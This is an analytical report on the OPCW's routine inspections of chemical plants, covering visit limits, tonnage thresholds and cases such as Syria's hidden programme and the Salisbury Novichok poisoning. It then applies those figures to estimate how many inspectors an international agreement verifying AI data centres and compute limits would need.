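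The OPCW's figures don't name countries, but they allow a rough estimate of how many plants the country with the most, presumably China, has. In the 2022 plan, four countries had between 50 and 350 sites in each of the Secretariat's three scoring pools, so the largest had up to about 1,050 OCPFs that inspectors had never visited. Including those they had visited, it might have had 1,200 to 1,500. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than 50 years to reach all 1,050, even if they made no repeat visits and nobody built another plant.

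The backlog may be growing. The top of the range rose from 330 sites per pool in the 2021 plan to 350 a year later. The pandemic explains some of the increase, since inspectors made only 38 OCPF visits worldwide in 2021.

### Where extra inspections would go

A larger inspection budget doesn't bring more visits to a country that already receives 20 a year. Suppose the largest country has 1,500 of the world's 4,815 inspectable Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs and receives 20 of the 147 visits made to such sites in 2024. The other countries then receive 127 visits for 3,315 sites, an average of one per site every 26 years. If the OPCW returns to 241 inspections a year and uses all the additional ones for these two types, the average interval falls to 20 years in the other countries but stays at 75 years in the largest.

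Many of the extra visits would also be repeats. By late 2021, three-quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected OCPFs left. The OPCW expected another 15 countries to reach that point within a few years, leaving four or five with large numbers. Together, five countries can receive at most 100 visits a year to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. If only five countries had had many uninspected OCPFs left in 2024, at least 47 of that year's 147 such visits would have had to go elsewhere, mostly to plants that inspectors had already seen. At 241 inspections a year, the minimum would be 88.

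Some governments have already complained in the Industry Cluster about repeat visits, and in 2019 the Secretariat changed how it selects plants so that a recently inspected one was less likely to be chosen again soon. The 2020 plan included 34 repeat visits to OCPFs, the 2021 plan 27 and the 2022 plan 16. Keeping that number low will be harder as more countries run out of uninspected plants.

### Whether visits should follow plants or countries

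The limit makes a violation at a single plant hardest to catch in the countries with the most plants. In a country with 1,500 sites, a ten-year violation at one of them has at most a 13% chance of being exposed, even if every visit to the plant would reveal it, compared with 27% for the average OCPF. A large industry also gives a government more equipment, chemists and suppliers to draw on, and more legitimate plants among which to hide an illicit one.

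But the treaty binds governments, and a sample of plants can reveal something about a government's conduct however many plants the country has. If 5% of a country's plants were breaking the rules and a visit to any of them would expose the violation, 20 random visits would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The chance is almost the same whether the country has 400 plants or 1,500. So 20 visits a year are a reasonable check on widespread cheating, or on whether a government's declarations are generally accurate, but a poor check on one secret production line.

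Targeting makes the low coverage somewhat less worrying. About 70% of OCPF inspections worldwide go to the highest-scoring pool. If the largest country's inspections follow that pattern, about 14 of its 20 a year go to the 350 or so plants in its top pool. Each of those plants would be inspected about once every 25 years, more often than the average OCPF worldwide. The country's other 700 never-inspected plants would share the remaining six or so inspections a year with its Schedule 3 sites and any plants being reinspected.

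One argument for spreading inspections across countries is that members have all accepted the same duties and should be treated equally. A government whose plants are inspected regularly may resent a neighbour whose plants are never inspected. In 2011 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a guideline that inspections should take place in at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the countries with inspectable facilities. The 2021 plan covered 44 of 79 such countries (56%), and the 2022 plan covered 42 (53%). Arias's total of 39 countries for 2025 would be just under half if the number with inspectable facilities were still 80, as it was at the end of 2024.

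That guideline counts countries, so one visit to a country with a single plant contributes as much as 20 visits to China. The selection method has no mechanism for balancing regions. The limit spreads visits somewhat by moving them out of the largest countries, and the reserve of repeat visits also helps spread them.

Spreading inspections across more countries also costs money. Inspecting several sites on one trip saves on travel, but this is easiest where there are many plants. The OPCW estimated that 57 such trips in 2018 saved more than €432,000, or about €7,600 each. Only ten of them covered more than one country, so a country with one inspectable plant usually needs its own trip unless a neighbour agrees to share one.

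Another argument for wider coverage is that it reaches countries where the national authority is weak and an outside check is worth more. The regional figures give this only limited support. In 2017 and 2018, Asia's share of inspections was 14 percentage points below its share of sites. More than half of that difference went to Western Europe and Others, where national authorities are generally among the best resourced. Africa had 1% of sites and received 1% of inspections. The 2022 plan fits the argument better, because most of Asia's shortfall went to Eastern Europe and Latin America.

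Spreading inspections evenly would still miss the countries with the weakest oversight, because a country whose authority has never looked for its plants may have declared none. Legal help and training for those authorities would probably do more in those countries than moving inspections there from China or India.

The limit of 20 visits a year is hard to defend as a way of finding violations, though it does keep a few large countries from taking up most of the programme. If it were removed and the rest of the formula stayed the same, a country with 1,500 sites could receive up to 78 visits a year, about two-fifths of all the visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs that a budget of 241 inspections would allow. Raising the limit to 40 would be a smaller step and would double the highest possible coverage in such a country, to 2.7%. Either change would require changing the treaty's Verification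 Annex, and the countries that would receive the extra visits would have the most reason to object.

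## Whether the thresholds capture the plants and programmes that pose the risk

Lifting the limit on visits to any one country would let inspectors see more of the declared plants, but thresholds set in tonnes mainly determine which plants are declared. A site that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of urea, a fertiliser, has to declare, while one that makes 20 tonnes a year of very potent drug ingredients usually does not. The declarations may therefore include many plants that would be nearly useless for making weapons and leave out some that would be useful.

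### Declared plants of little relevance

Tucker wrote in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007) that only about 10% to 15% of OCPFs have flexible equipment that could make warfare agents or their precursors. If that share has not changed, between 440 and 670 of the 4,441 OCPFs open to inspection at the end of 2024 had such equipment. At that year's rate of 137 OCPF visits, inspectors would take three to five years to visit each of these plants once, even if they visited no other OCPFs.

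The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General, also found that OCPFs vary widely. In *Verification* (2015), its working group judged a plant's relevance by how easily its operators could switch to making scheduled chemicals. Insecticide and herbicide plants ranked high because they are versatile, while urea and methanol plants offer few possibilities for conversion. Tucker was most concerned about plants that make compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and about those with multipurpose equipment and special ventilation for toxic fumes. Whether a plant must declare depends on its output, but neither the working group nor Tucker treated a large output as a sign of danger.

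The OPCW's relevance scores give a somewhat higher share of worrying plants than Tucker did. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs in the 2022 selection. The OPCW divided the rest into groups of 50% and 28% of the total, and the larger group almost certainly scored below 10. Among never-inspected sites, the median score was 9 in the middle third and 1 in the bottom third, so at least half the sites in each of those thirds scored below 10, as did 14% of the top third. That adds up to at least 38% of never-inspected sites, which is too many for the smaller group.

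The lowest score a never-inspected site can have is 1, which means it has a single plant making one of the least relevant types of product. At least half of the bottom third of never-inspected sites had this score, or about one in six of all never-inspected sites. This is a rough minimum for the number of simple plants, but the score counts plants, not products, and a single plant may make several products in turn.

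Low-scoring plants take up visits that could go to other sites. In the 2022 plan, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of the top third but received 25% of its inspections, or about 28 visits. This is probably because the Secretariat ranks sites within each country. If a country has only three plants, all of them simple, one still falls in the top third, and each is more likely to be selected than a plant in a country with hundreds.

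The Board's working group proposed exempting the makers of some products from declaring, as governments had already done for plants that make only hydrocarbons, explosives or polymers. Its examples were methanol, urea, formaldehyde, the petrol additive MTBE, soap, and some food and drink. An exempt site that switched to another product would have to declare.

Exemptions would help most in the countries with the most plants, because the limit there stays at 20 visits a year as long as at least 340 sites remain on the list. If half of a country's 1,500 sites became exempt, the shortest possible average interval between visits to a site would fall from 75 years to about 38. A country with 100 sites would gain less, because its limit would also drop, from eight visits a year to five, and the interval would fall only from 12.5 years to 10. The working group's list of products is short, so the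 real gains would probably be smaller.

### Relevant plants that do not have to declare

The working group also noted that a growing number of sites make small amounts of organic chemicals, some of which, such as powerful opioids for anaesthesia and toxins for cancer treatment, "may be highly relevant" to the treaty. Many of these sites fall below the OCPF thresholds.

Lowering the 200-tonne threshold for all plants would be too broad a remedy, because it would add many small makers of solvents and soap along with the few sites that matter. The working group instead asked for a review of the thresholds for plants making highly relevant chemicals. Lowering those thresholds while exempting low-scoring sites could make the list shorter and more useful. If governments removed the lowest-scoring half of OCPFs, about 2,220 sites, and added 500 small but relevant ones, inspectors making 137 visits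 a year would reach each site about every 20 years instead of every 32. The 500 is only illustrative, since nobody has been required to count these sites.

Some plants above the threshold also go undeclared because governments read the rules differently. The treaty refers to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and some countries do not apply this to chemicals made with microbes or enzymes. Others exempt plants whose product is a weak mixture. The Board thought that neither the method nor the purity should affect whether a plant must be declared. The disagreement over method affects more plants each year as biological production grows. An earlier working group expected biological processes to account for about 10% of chemical production by 2020.

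The Schedules have gaps too. According to Tucker, the negotiators limited Schedule 1 to chemicals that states were known to have stockpiled or turned into weapons, so every agent on it was more than 20 years old when the treaty came into force. In 2003 the Board warned that the number of harmful unlisted chemicals had grown significantly. In a passage that Tucker quotes, it said that inspectors would not be able to detect a violation involving these chemicals, except perhaps in a challenge inspection.

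Inspectors would struggle partly because of how they analyse samples. Under rules that governments adopted in 1997, a host can insist on software that reports only matches with chemicals in the OPCW's database. The Board recommended in 2003 that the database should include some unlisted chemicals, and in 2015 its working group called for continuous additions. Adding chemicals to the database would be easier than extending the Schedules, because no plant would have to declare anything new. But it would help only where inspectors take samples, which they rarely do.

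### What became of the Board's advice

Governments have followed the Board's advice on inspections more readily than its advice on thresholds. By 2007 the Board had recommended more OCPF inspections and a better way to choose the riskiest sites. At the end of 2011 governments agreed to increase inspections from 209 a year to 241 by 2014, with all the extra ones at OCPFs, according to the OPCW's announcement after its 1,000th OCPF inspection. The scoring formula also dates from 2011.

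The 2015 report made 18 recommendations. In the OPCW's *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (2015), the Director-General agreed with the report and assigned each recommendation to the Secretariat, to governments or to both. In October 2015 the Board's chairperson briefed the Industry Cluster on the recommendations that needed governments' approval. *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)* (Timperley, 2015) sets out the briefing, with examples of more and less relevant plants. The table shows what happened to four of the recommendations.

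| Recommendation | Who had to act | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt some low-relevance products | Governments | Exemptions still limited to products such as hydrocarbons and explosives |
| Reassess which product groups matter most | Secretariat, then possibly governments | The 2011 interim formula was still in use for 2022 |
| Review thresholds for highly relevant chemicals | Governments, with the Board's advice | Still 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for a PSF chemical |
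| Strengthen the OPCW's laboratory | Secretariat | The Director-General later reported added capabilities |

The laboratory was the easiest of the four to improve because the Secretariat could do so without changing any government's duties. Changing exemptions and thresholds requires agreement among governments that disagree about OCPFs. At the first Review Conference in 2003, for example, Pakistan said that more checks on "relatively harmless" organic chemicals should not come at the expense of checks on scheduled ones.

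Targeting has also been slow to improve. OPCW (2020) said the calculation should be improved to favour the most relevant plants within each third, but in the 2022 plan the score still made little difference within the thirds.

The working group's most ambitious idea was for the Secretariat to visit national authorities and check how they collect their data. A government that did well could receive fewer plant inspections. The Director-General planned to try this with willing governments before the Executive Council considered a wider programme. The Secretariat might find plants that an authority had overlooked, but it would learn little about a government that was hiding a weapons programme.

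### Attacks and thresholds compared

The tonnage thresholds for inspection are closer in scale to an arsenal than to a single attack. An OCPF or Schedule 3 site becomes inspectable at hundreds of tonnes a year, and Syria declared a little over a thousand tonnes of chemicals when it joined the treaty. The attack on the Syrian town of Duma in April 2018 killed 43 people and involved two cylinders of chlorine, which would hold about a tonne at most. The poisoning in Salisbury, England, a month earlier used an amount measured in grams.

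The OCPF threshold is about two orders of magnitude above the amount used in Duma and about eight orders of magnitude above the amount used in Salisbury. Cutting it to a tenth would still leave it about seven orders of magnitude above the Salisbury amount. The comparison is loose, because the threshold applies to a plant's ordinary output over a year and the attacks involved finished weapons. But it shows that a site could be far below the threshold and still make enough for an attack.

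This matters less if the purpose of inspections is to stop countries from building large stockpiles. A military programme on Syria's scale needs substantial plants, stores and supplies of ingredients. No practical threshold for civilian industry could cover an assassination, which needs none of these.

The next table asks whether any of three changes to the routine system would have exposed the main known cases.

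| Case | On a Schedule at the time | Lower tonnage | Longer list | More routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's hidden sarin and mustard programme | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chlorine attacks in Syria | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Novichok in Salisbury | No | No | Unlikely | No |

### Syria's undeclared programme

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But Syria left a great deal out of its declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times, and 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW reported were still unresolved when his government fell in December 2024.

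Syria declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). If 100 others were involved, Syria had declared about a fifth of the locations. By May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. At the same rate, about 20 of the 100 would have to be declared, and the original declaration would have covered a little over half of the locations it should have. The share could be lower, because the OPCW was still analysing documents and samples.

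That month an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, by Fadel Abdulghany of SNHR, puts the number at more than 70. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, France said the discovery had only begun to reveal the extent of the programme, while Russia called for the findings to be checked in a depoliticised way.

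The team succeeded because Syria's new government wanted the weapons found. The government had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and the OPCW had interviewed experts from the old programme. Even so, when inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, they learned that the cylinders were gone. The OPCW reported that, according to Syrian officials, the cylinders had left the base on 24 December for a scrapyard, where they were to be destroyed. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a completely accurate declaration.

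A lower tonnage threshold would not have exposed the programme, because a government must declare every chemical weapon and every plant built to make them, whatever the amount. Listing more chemicals would not have helped either, since sarin and sulfur mustard were already on Schedule 1. More routine inspections would also have missed the programme, because they cover only declared civilian plants.

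OPCW specialists held 27 rounds of consultations with Assad's government about its declaration, took samples, and never accepted that the declaration was complete. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes a statement by Arias that the May discovery confirmed what the Secretariat had been saying since 2014. So the OPCW had known for more than a decade, from questioning the declaration, that Syria was hiding something, but it could not find these weapons until the government changed.

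### Novichok and chlorine

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Soviet chemists had invented the Novichok agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but the Schedules did not list the one used in Salisbury. Using it was still illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon.

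According to Tucker, governments had left the Novichoks off the Schedules because Russia would not admit to having developed them and several Western countries feared that publishing their structures would help other governments and terrorists make them. A longer list therefore has a drawback, because the information that helps inspectors know what to look for is also available to everyone else.

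Listing the Novichok agent in Schedule 1 before 2018 would have required any government that held it to declare it, but a government planning a secret killing would probably not have complied. Listing would have had smaller practical benefits, since national laws and export controls would have covered the agent by name and inspectors could have searched for it in samples. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to visit the right laboratory. Governments added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2020, which makes a declared stock easier to check but does not lead inspectors to a hidden one.

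Chlorine is the reverse case, because its locations are well known. Water companies disinfect with it and manufacturers use it to make plastics. It is not on any Schedule, and because it contains no carbon, a plant that makes only chlorine is not an OCPF either. Lowering the OCPF threshold, even to one tonne, would not cover such a plant.

Yet attackers in Syria used chlorine more often than any other chemical weapon. The OPCW's fact-finding mission examined 76 allegations and concluded that attackers had used, or probably used, chemical weapons in 20 incidents, of which 14 involved chlorine, three sarin and three sulfur mustard.

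Phosgene is on Schedule 3, but chlorine is not. If governments had listed chlorine there, large producers would have declared their output in broad ranges, and inspectors might have visited a given plant once every few decades. A few missing cylinders would not have shown up in those figures. Even an exact count might not have helped, because a government can buy chlorine openly for its waterworks and later decide to drop some of it from a helicopter as a weapon.

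In these cases investigators worked back from the victims, the munitions and the places attacked. One was the attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, when a dropped cylinder injured 35 people. The OPCW's investigators concluded in January 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder. That finding came more than nine years after the attack, but no routine factory inspection could have provided the evidence for it.

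Other recent cases also fall outside the routine system. The Islamic State group fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Mari' in 2015, and armed groups don't file declarations. The OPCW has confirmed the riot control agent CS in battlefield samples from Ukraine. The Convention bans using CS as a method of warfare but allows police forces to hold it, so making it isn't in itself a violation.

### Whether the thresholds pushed violators elsewhere

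Defenders of the present system can reply that these cases are what we would expect if it were working. If inspections have pushed violators into secret facilities, which cost more and are easier to notice, the declared plants will show no sign of violations. Some governments may also decide that a secret programme isn't worth the trouble.

The treaty's wider record partly supports this argument. The number of countries with chemical weapons fell from nearly twenty in the 1980s to about six in 2010, according to The New Atlantis (2010), which credits the treaty. But the end of the Cold War also gave governments less reason to keep such weapons, and Iraq lost most of its arsenal after the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the treaty came into force. The treaty's ban and the destruction of declared stockpiles may also have contributed much more to the decline than inspections of civilian plants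 did.

Tucker accepted part of the argument. He thought violators were unlikely to make warfare agents at Schedule 2 plants, because inspectors watch those plants fairly closely, but that the limits on sample analysis gave violators a strong incentive to choose an unlisted agent. Displacing violators counts as a success only if the alternative is harder, more expensive or easier to detect. The thresholds hardly hinder violators who can escape scrutiny simply by changing the chemical or using a plant too small to have to declare.

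Syria is weak evidence that the thresholds push weapons programmes out of declared industry. Assad's government built much of its programme before Syria joined the treaty in 2013, so it cannot have hidden those sites to avoid routine OPCW inspections, which did not yet apply to it. The Soviet work on Novichoks also came before the treaty. Both cases show only that dangerous programmes can exist outside declared industry.

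Finding another secret programme outside the inspected plants would not settle whether the thresholds work. Violators might have gone there to avoid inspection, or inspectors might have been watching the wrong places all along. Better evidence would show what violators would have done without inspections.

The Syrian documents and interviews may provide direct evidence of displacement. Syria's civilian plants came under the treaty in October 2013, and the old government kept parts of its weapons programme for another eleven years. The records would be such evidence if they show that officials considered using a declarable factory and rejected it because inspectors might come. If officials never considered one because military sites already met their needs, the thresholds did not affect their choice.

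In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta and described it as a drug factory, and Iraq ran its programme under the name of a pesticide company. Such a cover story is riskier in a country where inspectors can ask to see the factory. If programmes since 1997 had used civilian cover much less often than earlier ones, that would suggest that inspections had made it harder to hide weapons work this way. So far, too few programmes are known to be confident of a trend.

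Governments could also look at the plants just below the thresholds. An unusually large number of flexible sites reporting 190 tonnes a year would suggest that some owners were avoiding inspection, though most would probably be avoiding paperwork. Trial visits to a random sample of small, flexible plants, with their governments' consent, would be more informative. If 300 visits found no violations, and each visit would have detected any violation at the plant, then probably no more than 1% of those plants were in violation. Finding weapons work at plants that were cheap to use and had never had to declare would be strong evidence that the thresholds had left out the wrong plants.

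## What the chemical figures imply for the size of an AI inspectorate

Governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would also have to choose thresholds and hire enough inspectors to check the sites above them. Several research groups have proposed such agreements, often with the OPCW as one of their models. Inspectors under these agreements would mostly visit data centres, the buildings that hold the specialised chips for training and running AI. The OPCW's records of how much work its visits take allow a rough estimate of the staff an AI agreement would need.

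### Inspector-days and cost per visit

In 2024 the OPCW's 200 industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days. One inspector-day is one inspector working on a mission for one day.

| Facility type | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| OCPF | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| All | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

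These averages depend on how much access governments agreed to give, as well as on how much there is to check. Inspections at OCPFs, for example, are limited to 24 hours, so their average of eight inspector-days doesn't show how long a team would need to find a hidden production run.

For 2026 the OPCW budgeted €33.2 million for verification and planned 210 industry inspections, so the average inspection could cost at most about €158,000. The actual figure should be lower because the same money pays for other work, including inspections of old and abandoned chemical weapons. In 2024 industry inspections accounted for 63% of all inspector-days. If they took the same share of the 2026 verification budget, the average cost would be about €100,000.

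One more visit probably costs much less. The 2027 budget adds 31 industry inspections and about €960,000 for verification, or €31,000 per additional inspection. Other costs may have changed between the two years, but a low figure makes sense because the OPCW already has a laboratory, a chemical database and most of the inspectors it needs. An AI inspectorate would first have to pay for its own equivalents of these. None of these figures includes the OPCW's separate budget for administration, international cooperation and other costs, which was €47.5 million in 2026.

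### A formula for the number of inspectors

The number of inspectors depends on four quantities:

Inspectors = sites × visits per site per year × inspector-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year

Field days are the days an inspector can spend on missions, after allowing for training, preparation, reports and leave. The 11 inspectors who joined the OPCW in September 2024 had to complete a 12-week training course, and serving inspectors take refresher courses.

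Suppose an agreement covered 300 large data centres, and inspectors visited each one once a year. Suppose each visit took 20 inspector-days, about as many as a Schedule 1 inspection, and each inspector spent 60 days a year in the field. The visits would take 6,000 inspector-days a year, 2.7 times the OPCW's total for industry inspections in 2024, and would require 100 inspectors. If each inspector could spend 100 days a year in the field, 60 would be enough.

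The figure of 300 is an estimate based on data from the research group Epoch AI, which finds data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, its *Data centers* dataset covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. According to its *Methodology*, the dataset covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If computing capacity is proportional to power, the sites outside the dataset would have about 18 GW. If those sites averaged 100 megawatts each, there would be about 184 of them, and about 283 sites in total. At an average of 50 megawatts, the total would be about 470.

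The count of 300 may be too low, because Epoch AI warns that its dataset misses many sites below 100 megawatts. It may also be too high, because the dataset can include sites still under construction. The count also depends on how sites are defined. Epoch AI generally treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart, and a team might need more than 20 inspector-days for a campus of that size.

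The next table varies the number of sites and the visit rate, keeping 20 inspector-days per visit and 60 field days per inspector.

| Sites | Visits per site per year | Inspector-days | Inspectors | Multiple of OPCW industry effort in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 33 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.04 (the OPCW's rate) | 240 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 1 | 6,000 | 100 | 2.7 |
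| 300 | 12 | 72,000 | 1,200 | 32 |
| 500 | 1 | 10,000 | 167 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,667 | 45 |

Four inspectors could give 300 data centres the coverage that the OPCW gives chemical plants, while visiting each data centre monthly would take 1,200 inspectors. The visit rate therefore affects the size of the inspectorate far more than the uncertainty about how many large data centres exist. The number of sites would matter as much only if the agreement also covered small clusters of chips, of which there could be thousands.

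Money would be a smaller obstacle than these multiples suggest. The OPCW's 2026 verification budget, divided by the 3,530 inspector-days that all its missions took in 2024, comes to about €9,400 a day. At that rate, 6,000 inspector-days a year would cost about €56 million. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt to build and equip, which puts the cost of the 99 sites in its dataset at roughly $600 billion, about ten thousand times the annual cost of inspections. But governments would probably have to pay for the inspections, and the OPCW's funding crisis shows that they do not always pay on time.

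### What AI proposals take from the OPCW

The proposals cover inspectors' powers in much more detail than their numbers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purposes, powers and governance of the OPCW and four other security arrangements. The four include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly building nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Despite that treaty, the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until defectors exposed it.

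Wasil and colleagues take several features from the OPCW: on-site and challenge inspections, council seats reserved for countries with advanced industries, and help with peaceful uses of the technology as a reason to join. They say the power to make challenge inspections plays a crucial role in the OPCW's effectiveness, but this is hard to show because no government has ever requested one. The power may deter some violations, but members of an AI agreement that relied on it could be just as reluctant to use it.

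Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and supply a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) to be in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

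The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the chemical treaty, but an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection, whereas blocking one under the chemical treaty takes three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council. The members of the draft's Council would also fund the regular budget. With only two contributors, one government's refusal to pay could leave a much larger shortfall than the OPCW's in 2026, which is a quarter of its budget.

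Two other features of the draft would make inspectors' work easier than it is at the OPCW. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days, instead of once a year. And while the OPCW has to accept the chemical industry's layout as it is, the draft treaty's technical body could order a country to move its chips into fewer buildings if there were too many to monitor. That would reduce the number of sites, which is the first number in the sizing formula.

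Scher and colleagues base their continuous checks on precedents other than the OPCW, including the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two resident inspectors at each of 300 data centres would be 600 people, six times the staff in the yearly-visit example.

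*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also starts from an IAEA framework. It covers how to check compliance, but not which organisation should do it, and only for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It sets out six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sizing formula covers only part of this work, since it leaves out the analysts who would examine what the devices record and the intelligence agencies' own staff.

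More recent work relies even more on hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls IAEA and OPCW verification indispensable but notes that agreements are hard to enforce when governments are in conflict. It suggests a multilateral body that would certify compliance through devices on the chips and conduct audits when someone contested the results. Such a body might need few field inspectors, but only if governments trusted the devices.

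### How data centres differ from chemical plants

There are fewer large data centres than chemical plants, and the five largest in Epoch AI's dataset account for 28% of the power at its 99 sites. Monthly visits to those five, at 20 inspector-days each, would take 1,200 inspector-days a year, about half of what the OPCW devotes to the whole chemical industry.

The 99 sites are also concentrated in one country, with 37 of them in just five American states. The OPCW's limit on visits to each country would therefore be a poor rule to copy. Under it, a country with 150 data centres could receive only ten visits a year, an average of one per site every 15 years, no matter how many inspectors there were.

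A violation could begin and end between yearly inspections. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach their limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and would take about 11 minutes if it could use all of that power on one job. Even if a training run lasted three months, a randomly timed yearly visit would have only a one-in-four chance of falling during it.

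The formula for a chemical plant's chance of being caught breaking the rules gives a very low chance for AI sites unless inspectors can also learn what a site did before they arrived. At Schedule 1 chemical facilities, they do this by checking accounts for the previous three years. A data centre could keep similar records, but its operator might be able to delete or alter them, so inspectors would need recording devices that the operator could not tamper with unnoticed.

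AI inspectors would also have to work out what each computation was for. A chemical plant's pipes, reactors and residues give some idea of what it makes, but two data centres with the same chips may look identical even if one is running a chatbot and the other is training a prohibited system. According to Baker and colleagues, determining how a data centre is used is a large step beyond locating it.

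One of the proposed methods resembles the chemical accounts that inspectors check at Schedule 2 plants. The operator would declare the site's computing jobs, and inspectors would repeat parts of them on trusted machines to see whether the results matched. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing done there. Like the chemical accounts, this method has a margin of error, and a small undeclared job could fall within it.

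Software can help with the sorting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that programs using measurements such as power and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Those results came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against operators who disguise their work. Even without cheating, a program that was wrong about 5% of 10,000 jobs would give inspectors 500 wrong results.

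A computing threshold also goes out of date faster than one measured in tonnes. A tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient makes about as much nerve agent today as it did in 1997. But each year developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to train an AI system of a given ability, according to Scher and colleagues. If that continued, two and a half years from now a single H100 could do what 16 can do today, and the threshold would have to fall to match. The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods partly to prevent this.

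The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold tenfold. The computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models. A regulator would want to raise the threshold if it were interested only in the most advanced systems, but lower it if it were worried about a fixed level of danger, which could add thousands of sites to the inspectors' list.

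Whoever sets the threshold would need to be able to change it quickly. The OPCW's members have not changed their tonnage thresholds despite a 2015 recommendation to review them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly review the limit. The panel could adjust it when a model matched earlier performance with less computing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

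The inspectorate would also have to grow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That record tracks only the largest site, so the number of sites may be growing more slowly. If the number of sites doubled from 300 to 600 and the staff stayed at 100, inspectors would reach each site every two years instead of every year. The OPCW's Schedule 2 backlog probably arose in the same way.

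### Full coverage or a sample

The case for covering every site depends on how much harm one missed violation could do. If a single prohibited training run could lead to human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, then an agreement under which inspectors check 4% of sites a year is hardly better than none. People who expect less severe harm can accept a higher chance of missing a violation.

Nuclear inspections show that full coverage is possible on this scale. The IAEA monitors more than twice as many facilities as the 300 in the example, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that help it track material and equipment. Cameras and sensors can work around the clock, so they could catch a violation that lasts only days or minutes. Inspectors would still have to install the devices and check that nobody had tampered with them.

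The equipment for AI is not ready, however. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Devices outside the chips could be fitted to existing hardware, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both kinds until much more research is done. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. The first needs a large permanent staff, and the second would be very expensive for the owners.

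Constant monitoring is also politically difficult. The first START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, allowed each side to keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. Its successor, New START, dropped continuous monitoring at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the reasons were expense and greater trust between the two countries. Data centres hold trade secrets, users' data and sometimes military work, so governments may resist a permanent foreign presence even if they can afford it.

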